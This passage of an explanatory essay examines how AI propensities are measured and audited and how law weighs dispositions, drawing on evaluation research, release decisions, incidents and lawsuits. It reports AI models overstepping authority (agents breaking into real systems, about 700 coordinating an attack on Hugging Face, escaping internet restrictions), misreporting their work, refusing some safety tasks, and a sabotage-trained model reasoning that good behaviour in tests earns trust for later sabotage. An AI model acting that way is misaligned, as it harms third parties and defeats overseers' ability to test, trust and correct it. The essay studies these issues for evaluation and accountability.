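where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a sets how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success.

But a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One question in the paper offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50 per cent, or $500 with a probability of 1 per cent. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very timid model will take the $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an ideal band, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and multiply two curves:

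P = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the model's propensity, in this case its risk aversion, and A scales the result so that a model in the middle of the band succeeds with probability 1. The paper places the band for the money question between −3 and 1. With a = 1 and the paper's adjustment for the band's width, a model at −1 is certain to choose correctly, a model at the upper limit of 1 does so about 54 per cent of the time, and a model at 2 does so about 17 per cent of the time.

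A purchasing agent cannot invent bids too rarely, so this propensity has no lower limit. Without that limit, the formula becomes a reversed exam curve, in which success only falls as the propensity rises. Candour in general has both limits, since an agent that tells every wholesaler the most the café would pay is no use to the café.

To test the model, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, assigned each question its band. The researchers then used system prompts to push a dozen language models towards either extreme in graded steps. They estimated each model's θ as the value that made its answers most probable.

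For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimate closely followed the instructions, with a correlation of at least 0.9. This supports the measure, but it also means that a paragraph of instructions can greatly change a model's propensities. The propensity that matters in the cup case is therefore that of the model running with the café chain's prompt, and a developer can't audit every prompt its customers will write.

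A propensity score should also help predict behaviour on tasks not designed to measure it. On six existing tests, the researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, with and without information about propensities. They measured its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tests the program had not seen, the extra information raised accuracy by 0.019, a small but statistically significant gain. On tests it had seen, the gain was close to zero.

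The bands are also uncertain. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities and had one AI model write each question to fit a particular band. A second model, which was not given the intended band, chose exactly the same one for 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. The best answer to the money question can be calculated, but judging a supplier negotiation requires someone to set a standard. A later section discusses tests built from legal rules.

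### When the test hides the disposition

These methods all assume that an auditor can learn what a model would do in a situation by putting it in that situation. Philosophers call the underlying idea the simple conditional analysis. It holds that a thing is disposed to react to a condition in a certain way if and only if it would react that way if the condition occurred. On this account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

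*Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), by the philosopher C. B. Martin, gives a counterexample to this. A live wire is attached to a device that detects when anything is about to touch the wire and instantly cuts the current. Because the wire is live, it is disposed to conduct electricity to whatever touches it, but if something did touch it, no current would flow. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes or creates a disposition in the conditions that would test it.

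A mask stops a disposition from showing but leaves it in place. A glass packed in bubble wrap is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. A mimic makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. *Finkish Dispositions* (David Lewis, 1997) discusses an example in which foam plates make an unpleasant noise when struck, and a man who hates the noise comes and tears them apart. The plates would end up in pieces if someone struck them, even though they aren't fragile.

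Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can mask a disposition during an audit. For example, a model may be ready to deceive real wholesalers but behave well whenever it suspects a test. If the suspicion instead changes what the model is inclined to do, it works more like a fink. It is hard to say which description fits a language model, and an auditor would see the same honest emails either way.

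Treutlein and colleagues describe a model that masked its tendencies. They had trained it to sabotage Anthropic, and in one simulation an employee pressed it to release another AI system without authorisation. Its reasoning covered whether the situation was real or a test, and included the possibility that refusing in a test might earn trust it could use for sabotage later. The model then refused. An auditor who read only the refusal would have concluded that the model was behaving well.

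A model's behavior can mimic a tendency it doesn't have, making the model look worse or better than it is. Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. It suggests that the models may be following a familiar kind of story rather than trying to prevent harm. If so, an auditor who only counted reports would wrongly conclude that the models were concerned about wrongdoing.

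Some philosophers repair the conditional analysis by adding that nothing must interfere. This risks making the definition empty, because whenever a fragile glass is struck and doesn't break, they can say that something interfered. Auditors can take a more practical approach and make the test so similar to real use that the model can't distinguish the two.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has studied how models recognize that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the team reran tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent in the simulation. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the simulated environment gave them few clues. When asked, however,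 they could tell the alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks in those tests were suspicious. None of the three Claude models described in that publication sabotaged any research, although two often refused to help with certain safety tasks.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the clues in Petri's simulated environment, but it kept suspicious features of the tasks where they were needed to elicit the behaviour being tested. For *Petri 2.0*, researchers rewrote seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor model redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic suspects that some missed temptations that researchers had hidden more carefully.

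Another approach is to give the auditor model real materials. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked a judge model to compare pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so a judge that could only guess would produce a rate of 50%.

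Researchers ran 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten for each of five debugging tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The realism win rate was 4.6 per cent in ordinary Petri audits, where the auditor model makes up the system prompt, tools and code. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the auditor could draw on real prompts, tools and codebases, though the audits were still recognisable more often than not.

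Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about earlier results, because if the model had been strongly suppressing its cheating when it suspected a test, the more realistic audits should have begun to reveal it. But Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it, and these audits did not come close to creating that certainty. Real materials did little to make a scenario in which the model could prevent its own shutdown more realistic. Its win rate was close to zero, and rewriting the seed and adding the materials together raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

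According to Meridian Labs, the Petri add-on Dish runs the target model inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with the real system prompt and tools, while the auditor model plays the user.

Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests that real users had sent to chatbots, the models expressed suspicion of a test about 1 per cent of the time. If suspecting a test makes a model behave well, the model may therefore behave well in some real cases too, but a developer would be unwise to rely on this.

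Of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the ones that most often remarked that they might be in a test, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. Their behaviour in real use is therefore harder to predict, according to Anthropic. The company also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts from internal use, outside testers and research into how the models work internally.

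### Looking for a disposition that someone planted

Researchers can check whether audits work by giving a model a bad disposition and seeing whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

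The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. When the researchers also gave it transcripts from Petri's standard seeds, its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9 per cent. The effect varied widely between behaviours. With the transcripts, the number of attempts in which it identified undue deference to users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, while its successes in identifying a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, so they don't cover many of the behaviours on the list.

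The best tool had another model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It raised the investigator's success rate to 58.0 per cent, which still left the planted behaviour undetected in about two attempts out of five. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models had also gone through the stronger training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable one might do better.

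Treutlein and colleagues tested a fuller audit on an easier problem. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide this from auditors. A researcher who normally works on Anthropic's release audits was given these three and two harmless versions, and had two hours with the Petri results to decide which ones had been trained to sabotage.

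He identified all five correctly and put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent. Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge model had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but those transcripts barely affected an average over about 2,100, many of which showed minor misbehaviour of other kinds. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

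The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, as a lawyer might look for one incriminating email. An average is useful for estimating how often something happens, but it can easily hide a rare act that matters more than all the others. The result also covers only saboteurs that did not try to deceive the auditor. A model that recognised the audit and behaved well throughout would leave no incriminating transcript.

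### How much a clean audit can rule out

If an audit of 2,300 independent runs finds no failures, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails in at most about 0.13 per cent of runs. If the probability of failure in each run is p, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^2300, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0013. A model with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

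At a rate of 0.13 per cent, 10 million uses would produce about 13,000 failures. The model in the earlier example, which invents one bid in 1,000 negotiations, falls below this limit and would have about a 10 per cent chance of getting through 2,300 simulated negotiations without a lie. An auditor would need about 3 million clean runs to rule out rates above one in a million.

The limit also assumes that every run provides new evidence. If the 2,300 runs come from only 1,150 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the auditor has evidence from only 1,150 runs, and the limit doubles to about 0.26 per cent. The judge model may also miss failures. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, the original limit of 0.13 per cent rises to about 0.16 per cent.

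Even with independent runs and a perfect judge, the limit applies only to the population of situations from which the auditor drew the scenarios. Suppose one real use in 200 involves a kind of negotiation that no seed covers, and the model lies in half of those. Over 10 million uses, it would tell 25,000 lies, nearly twice the supposed maximum, even though the audit was clean. More runs of the same seeds would lower the calculated limit without revealing any of those lies. If the seeds are instead much more provocative than real use, the limit may overstate how often the model could lie in practice, but the auditor can't calculate by how much.

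A model that never misbehaves in one test may still misbehave in a similar one, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that UK AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, in simulations. Both tests concern a model exceeding its authority, but they rank the two models in opposite orders.

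A developer can get closer to a forecast by sampling tasks from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents simulations of such tasks as a way to forecast misaligned behaviour. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These simulations are a reasonable basis for forecasting behaviour in coding at OpenAI, but a much weaker one for a café that wants the model to buy cups. People may also give a more capable model jobs that they never gave the old one.

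### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers use this kind of evidence to make release decisions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

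Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work, though according to Mint it had improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A purchasing agent poses the same problem, since the agent that tries hardest to get a lower price may also be the most willing to invent a quote.

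OpenAI judged the model's disposition by its own standard, without a victim or a legal claim. It also didn't need to know which situations the model would meet in deployment, or how often, to justify its caution. Failures in a test show that the model will behave badly in some situations, however the testers chose them, but a clean result reveals little about situations they left out.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, GPT-6.1. The company had paused training of its most capable systems after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. By the time of the release, it had cut off the models' internet access and then resumed training.

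## What one incident shows about a tendency, and a tendency about one incident

OpenAI paused training after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access. An agent that does this once might do it every day or once in 100 million attempts. To find out which, an investigator needs to know how many chances the agent had.

### From one harm to a failure rate

Suppose two purchasing models are on the market. The careful model causes one harm per 100 million uses, and the careless model causes one per million. An investigator learns that one of them has caused exactly one harm, but doesn't know which.

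If a model causes harm at a rate r per use and people have used it N times, the expected number of harms is λ = r × N. When harms are rare and independent, the probability of exactly one is close to λe^(−λ). After 100,000 uses, λ is 0.1 for the careless model and 0.001 for the careful one, so the probability of exactly one harm is about 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. Exactly one harm is therefore about 90 times as likely with the careless model as with the careful one.

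After 100 million uses, a single harm is instead evidence that the model is the careful one. The careful model would be expected to cause about one harm in that many uses. The careless model would be expected to cause about 100, so it would be extremely unlikely to cause only one.

| Uses so far | Chance of exactly one harm, careful model | Chance of exactly one harm, careless model | Which model the evidence favours |
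|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.0% | Careless, about 90 to 1 |
| 4.65 million | 4.4% | 4.4% | Neither |
| 100 million | 37% | Practically zero | Careful, overwhelmingly |

The investigator also has to consider how common careless models are. If only one model in 100 is careless, the odds start at 99 to 1 against this model being careless, and a harm in the first 100,000 uses brings them only to about even.

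The investigator would learn even less from a judgment in the wholesaler's favour. It would establish that the agent caused this loss, but a court usually has no reason to report how many other negotiations the model has handled, because the wholesaler's loss is the same however many there were. The judgment also wouldn't establish whether the model had caused other harms, so the investigator would know only that it had caused at least one. After 100,000 uses, at least one harm is about 95 times as likely with the careless model as with the careful one. After 100 million uses, it is only about 1.6 times as likely, because the careful model has a 63 per cent chance of having harmed someone and the careless model almost certainly has. After a billion uses, both models will almost certainly have harmed someone, so the judgment is almost no evidence of which one is in use.

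### The Blue Bus problem

An auditor who has measured a tendency may want to use it to draw conclusions about a particular event. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about this kind of inference for decades, often using examples about buses. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) describes the accident that inspired these examples. Early one January morning in 1941, a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. The bus didn't stop, and she hadn't seen any markings on it. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. In 1945 the state's highest court held that her evidence was not enough, although it allowed that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured her claim.

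In the usual hypothetical version, the Blue Bus Company runs 80 of every 100 buses in town, and an unidentified bus injures someone. A civil claimant only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and 80 per cent is well above half. Yet most people are reluctant to make the company pay on that evidence alone, and would be much less reluctant if a witness said the bus was blue. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that this difference seems to remain even if witnesses are wrong often enough that the probability is the same in both cases.

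In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines a town where Red Cab operates six out of ten cabs and an unidentified cab causes a crash. She argues that people find Red Cab's share inadequate as evidence because it lacks a causal connection to the fact it is supposed to prove. If the cab was red, its colour would explain why it looked red to a witness. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain why one of them drove badly. But Red Cab's share of the town's cabs neither caused the crash nor resulted from it.

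Thomson supports this with an argument about knowledge. Bert holds only five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so Alfred believes that Bert will lose. Bert does lose, but Alfred didn't know that he would, and wouldn't have known even with a million tickets. Nothing guaranteed that his belief was true, so he was right only by luck. A jury's verdict is more serious than a remark about a lottery, because it imposes liability on someone. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson concludes that a verdict based on the cab figures alone would be unjust, because it would be correct only by luck.

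### Replies to Thomson

One objection to Thomson's view is that it leads courts to make more mistakes. On these facts, courts would be right 60 per cent of the time if they always found against Red Cab, but only 40 per cent of the time if they always dismissed the claim. Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic, and says that individualized evidence is valuable for some reason other than raising the probability. She must therefore defend the extra mistakes, and her appeal to luck may not persuade an injured claimant.

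Others share her reluctance but explain it differently. Ross lists several explanations, including the proposal that evidence should be sensitive to the truth, which means roughly that the evidence would probably have been different if the claim were false. If the bus had been green, a witness would probably not have reported a blue one, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 80 per cent of the buses.

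The effect on drivers complicates both positions. A court that accepts market share as proof makes Red Cab pay for both its own unwitnessed accidents and Green Cab's, which gives Green Cab little reason to train its drivers. If a court rejects such proof, neither company pays for these accidents. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court found a compromise. Women injured by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy could not show who had made the pills, so the court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share.

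Whether such a compromise is acceptable depends on what tort law is for. Gifford (2005), in *The Challenge to the Individual Causation Requirement in Mass Products Torts*, reports that theorists who want tort law to minimise or spread losses consider the individual causation requirement old-fashioned. Corrective-justice theorists, who think tort law makes wrongdoers repair the harm they did to particular victims, have a much stronger reason to keep it.

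In many medical cases, there is little evidence of causation besides statistics. Smith-Drelich (2020) explains in *Performative Causation* that plaintiffs have to prove that a particular defendant caused their injury, while epidemiology mostly shows what happens across a population. Courts can't require direct observation of how a cancer began, but they can give some weight to a defendant's carelessness. Abraham (2013) argues that evidence of negligence is always at least some evidence of causation. Conduct usually counts as careless because it makes harm more likely, so proof that a company was careless makes it more plausible that the company caused the harm.

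### A plaintiff whose best evidence is an audit score

Suppose the wholesaler remembers being told about a rival's lower offer, but the café chain has deleted the agent's records and nobody can find out whether the offer existed. The wholesaler obtains an audit, weighted to reflect real use, which estimates that the model invents bids in 14 of every 1,000 negotiations.

That figure alone can't show whether this bid was probably false. Suppose the agent invents a rival offer in 14 of every 1,000 negotiations and passes on a genuine one in another 100. Then 14 of the 114 offers it mentions are invented, or 12 per cent. If genuine offers come up only five times in 1,000, the invented share is 14 out of 19, or 74 per cent. The wholesaler would comfortably meet the civil standard in the second market but fall far short of it in the first, even though the agent is equally prone to lie in both.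 An auditor looking for dishonesty may never have measured how often the model reports real offers.

Thomson's account separates the wholesaler's case, with its 74 per cent figure, from Betty Smith's. A disposition to invent bids would help to cause both the lies in the audit and a lie to the wholesaler, whereas a company's share of the buses doesn't make any bus swerve. Thomson accepts statistics when a common cause links them to the particular event. Her example is an employer whose workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population. The figures are evidence that the employer intends to discriminate, and that intention would explain both the figures and the refusal to hire a particular applicant.

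The sensitivity test gives the opposite result, because the audit took place before the negotiation and its score would have been the same if the rival's offer had been genuine. A court could reasonably treat the score as support for the claim but also ask for evidence from the negotiation itself, such as the rival's denial or a saved note in which the agent makes up the figure. The wholesaler might also have to show that the score is admissible under the rules that restrict character evidence.

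An audit can be more useful when the victim doesn't know which model was involved. Suppose a fraudster must have used one of two models, A with 80 per cent of the market and B with 20 per cent. If audits show that B helps with this kind of fraud ten times as often as A, B accounts for 200 of every 280 such frauds, or about 71 per cent. Market share alone would suggest A, so the audits reverse the conclusion, although the claimant still has no evidence from the fraud itself.

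### Good and bad dispositions, with and without harm

Because neither inference is reliable by itself, a model's disposition and its record of harm can come apart.

| | Someone is harmed | Nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Good disposition | The careful model tells one costly lie in 100 million uses. The victim may sue, but a developer who took reasonable care has a defence in negligence. | The careful model gets through 100,000 uses without a harm. Neither a court nor an auditor has anything to object to. |
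| Bad disposition | The careless model cheats a wholesaler in its first 100,000 uses. The auditor objects to the model, and a court may hold the developer liable if it was careless. | The careless model gets through 100,000 uses without a harm. Nobody has a claim for damages, but the auditor may still reject the model. |

Mismatches between a model's disposition and its legal record aren't rare. The careful model has a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one person in 100 million uses, and the careless model has about a 90 per cent chance of harming nobody in 100,000 uses. A widely used careful model may therefore have a worse legal record than a rarely used careless one.

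### Luck in how things turn out

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem of moral luck famous in two papers, both called *Moral Luck* and first published in 1976. Nagel starts from the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control. He then describes a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. If people are walking there, the driver kills someone and is blamed for the death, but if the pavement is empty, the driver is judged much less harshly, despite having no control over who was there.

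Nagel doesn't think we can simply follow the belief about control. People don't control their characters or the situations they face either, so if we removed everything due to luck, there would be almost nothing left to judge. One of his examples is a man who leaves Germany on business in 1930 and lives quietly in Argentina, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. If we judged people by their dispositions, we would treat the emigrant and the officer alike. Most people would judge them differently, even if they were certain what the emigrant would have done.

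Williams pays more attention to how agents see their own conduct. He imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and may want to make amends even though nobody thinks he did wrong. In another example, a painter modelled on Gauguin abandons his family for his art, and only his later success could justify the choice, if anything could. For Williams, the results of an act can change what the agent has to answer for, even when what the agent knew and intended stays the same.

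The law also gives weight to results. Thomson observes that murder carries a heavier penalty than attempted murder, although a careful attempt may fail purely by luck. She mentions one practical argument for the difference: if the penalties were equal, someone might have a motive to try again after a failed attempt.

Tort law has a better reason to follow outcomes, because it has to decide who bears a loss. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian, one of them has to pay the hospital bill, and it seems fairer that the driver should. If the driver hits nobody, there is no bill. Waiting for harm also spares courts from investigating every careless act, and the prospect of paying can still encourage people to take care.

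The objection to liability for outcomes is that the damages a developer owes have little to do with how serious its fault was. Two developers might skip the same test, and one might owe millions while the other owes nothing. Insurance reduces the difference by spreading the cost among those who take the risk. New Zealand goes further and compensates most accidental injuries from a public scheme, regardless of fault. Liability for outcomes also deters poorly when a rare harm would cost more than the developer owns, because the developer can't lose more than that. These objections support checking models before release, but they don't show that a lucky developer should pay damages to people it never harmed.

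### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The records of those tests are data about the models' propensities, and the break-ins may also have been legal wrongs.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, and Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus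 4.6.

The first disclosure counted six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found seven affected runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because the wider search included much unrelated work. Neither figure measures a model's propensity to attack real systems. To estimate that, an auditor would need to know how often the model had an open connection, a task that invited an attack and some sign that the target was real, and how often it attacked under those conditions.

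A court and an auditor would also count the Opus 4.7 incident differently. Four runs reached the same organisation, so a court would count one victim, while an auditor would count four runs in which the model recognised that the system was real and kept going. Because all four runs came from the same exercise, they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than runs from four different exercises would be.

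The July disclosure presented it as somewhat reassuring that the internal research model had stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic cautioned against concluding much from isolated incidents, and that caution turned out to be justified. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the same reasoning led it to continue after every warning, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

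Replays can't establish what a model knew, which might matter to a court. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of the simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. Researchers had shown the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model. Those copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but the model had clearly said so at only about 1 per cent of its steps during the incident. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and describes the behaviour as reckless. These descriptions of the model don't establish that a person or company had the mental state required for a legal wrong.

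Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, partly because none of them had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic then built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, as it does for Petri scores in general. The models also took such actions only when they thought at least part of the situation was fake, as it was in the test.

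Luck also affected how much harm occurred. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software belonged to security companies checking new software in isolated environments. If hospitals had installed it instead, the model's behaviour would have been the same, but the legal claims could have been far larger.

The other major case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. That is more than half of the agents that found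 the message board, but a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The 700 were not independent cases, because the agents recruited and instructed one another. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records and describes those agents as often unreliable.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigators should look beyond the event itself and establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. A court awarding damages to Hugging Face would not need to answer that question.

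### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue OpenAI over the hack, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September, although no AI agent has hacked it as far as it knows. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission, and claims that California's unfair competition law gives it the right to ask for one. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

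Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that the non-profit argues OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and removing that defence doesn't prove what the company knew.

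In a separate suit, California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to run them in a flawed test environment, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. His claim therefore concerns OpenAI's decision about testing. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports. That suit cites several past break-ins as evidence of a continuing danger that justifies restricting what the company does next.

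According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Without the number of test runs, neither figure gives a failure rate or shows whether OpenAI's models are more prone to this than its competitors'. California may not need a rate to show that the attack was foreseeable. If enough of those incidents came before July, OpenAI had good reason to expect another, however many tests had gone well.

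## How the law treats the dispositions of people, animals, employees and products

California can use earlier incidents to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. A US court would be much less willing to consider the same incidents as evidence that OpenAI is a careless company and therefore probably acted carelessly in July. Courts are wary of inferring what someone did from their character, and a criminal court may not convict a person merely for being disposed to do wrong. But judges regularly hear evidence about how a dog, an employee or a lawnmower tended to behave, as long as someone has already been harmed.

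### A crime without an act

In the early 1960s, California law made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum sentence of 90 days in jail. Police in Los Angeles stopped a man who, as far as they knew, was doing nothing illegal, and found what looked like needle marks on his arms. He denied ever using narcotics and blamed an allergy from his time in the military. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him either for using drugs in Los Angeles or for being an addict there. The judge explained that addiction was a chronic condition that a single examination could establish, and that the police could arrest an addict at any time until he reformed.

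In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the jury convicted Robinson without saying on which basis. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction as cruel and unusual punishment. It compared making addiction a crime to making it a crime to be mentally ill or have leprosy. The Court said addiction was apparently an illness that people could contract innocently, and that some were born with it.

That reasoning leaves it unclear whether the law was unfair because addicts can't help being addicts or because being an addict isn't an act. The difference mattered six years later in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Powell v. Texas*. Leroy Powell, convicted of being drunk in public, argued that chronic alcoholism had left him no choice. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four of the nine justices, replied that *Robinson* required only that the accused "has committed some act", and Powell had gone out drunk.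 The four dissenters thought a state may not punish people for a condition they are powerless to change. Justice Byron White cast the deciding vote against Powell on a narrower ground. According to the Court's summary of his opinion, he would have protected alcoholics who couldn't resist the urge to drink from being punished for drinking, but Powell hadn't shown that he was unable to stay off the streets.

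So *Powell* produced no majority for either explanation. The Congressional Research Service (2024) nevertheless summarises *Robinson* as barring punishment for a status or punishment without some conduct. *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a city's ban on camping in public places, left that rule in place. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Robinson*'s approach had been unprecedented, the ABA Journal reports, but he did not overrule it, because the city had banned actions rather than a status.

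### Confining people for what they might do

*Robinson* barred California from treating addiction as a crime, but states could still act on a disposition in other ways. The Court said that a state might force addicts into treatment, even if this meant confining them, and might quarantine people with an infectious disease.

Preventive detention rests on the same distinction. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets judges hold some arrested people before trial because releasing them would endanger others. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), it upheld a law that allowed certain sex offenders to be confined after their sentences ended. The Court classed the first as regulation and the second as civil commitment, rather than punishment. Both laws required more than a prediction of danger. The first applied to people under arrest for serious crimes, and the second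 required a mental abnormality and an earlier charge or conviction for a sexual offence.

Marshall's opinion in *Powell* gives a good reason to be wary of this distinction. A jail term for drunkenness is short and has a legal limit. When the state instead commits a person for treatment, it calls the confinement preventive and doesn't accuse him of guilt, but he typically stays until he is "cured". If no effective treatment exists, he may stay indefinitely in what amounts to a jail with a hospital sign.

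### Character, and why habit is different

A court usually can't use a person's character to decide whether they committed a particular act. Suppose a human buyer had negotiated with the wholesaler. Under Rule 404 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023), the wholesaler could not call the buyer's former suppliers to testify that he was a liar and so had probably lied this time. It could use an earlier lie for another purpose, such as showing that the false quote was not an honest mistake.

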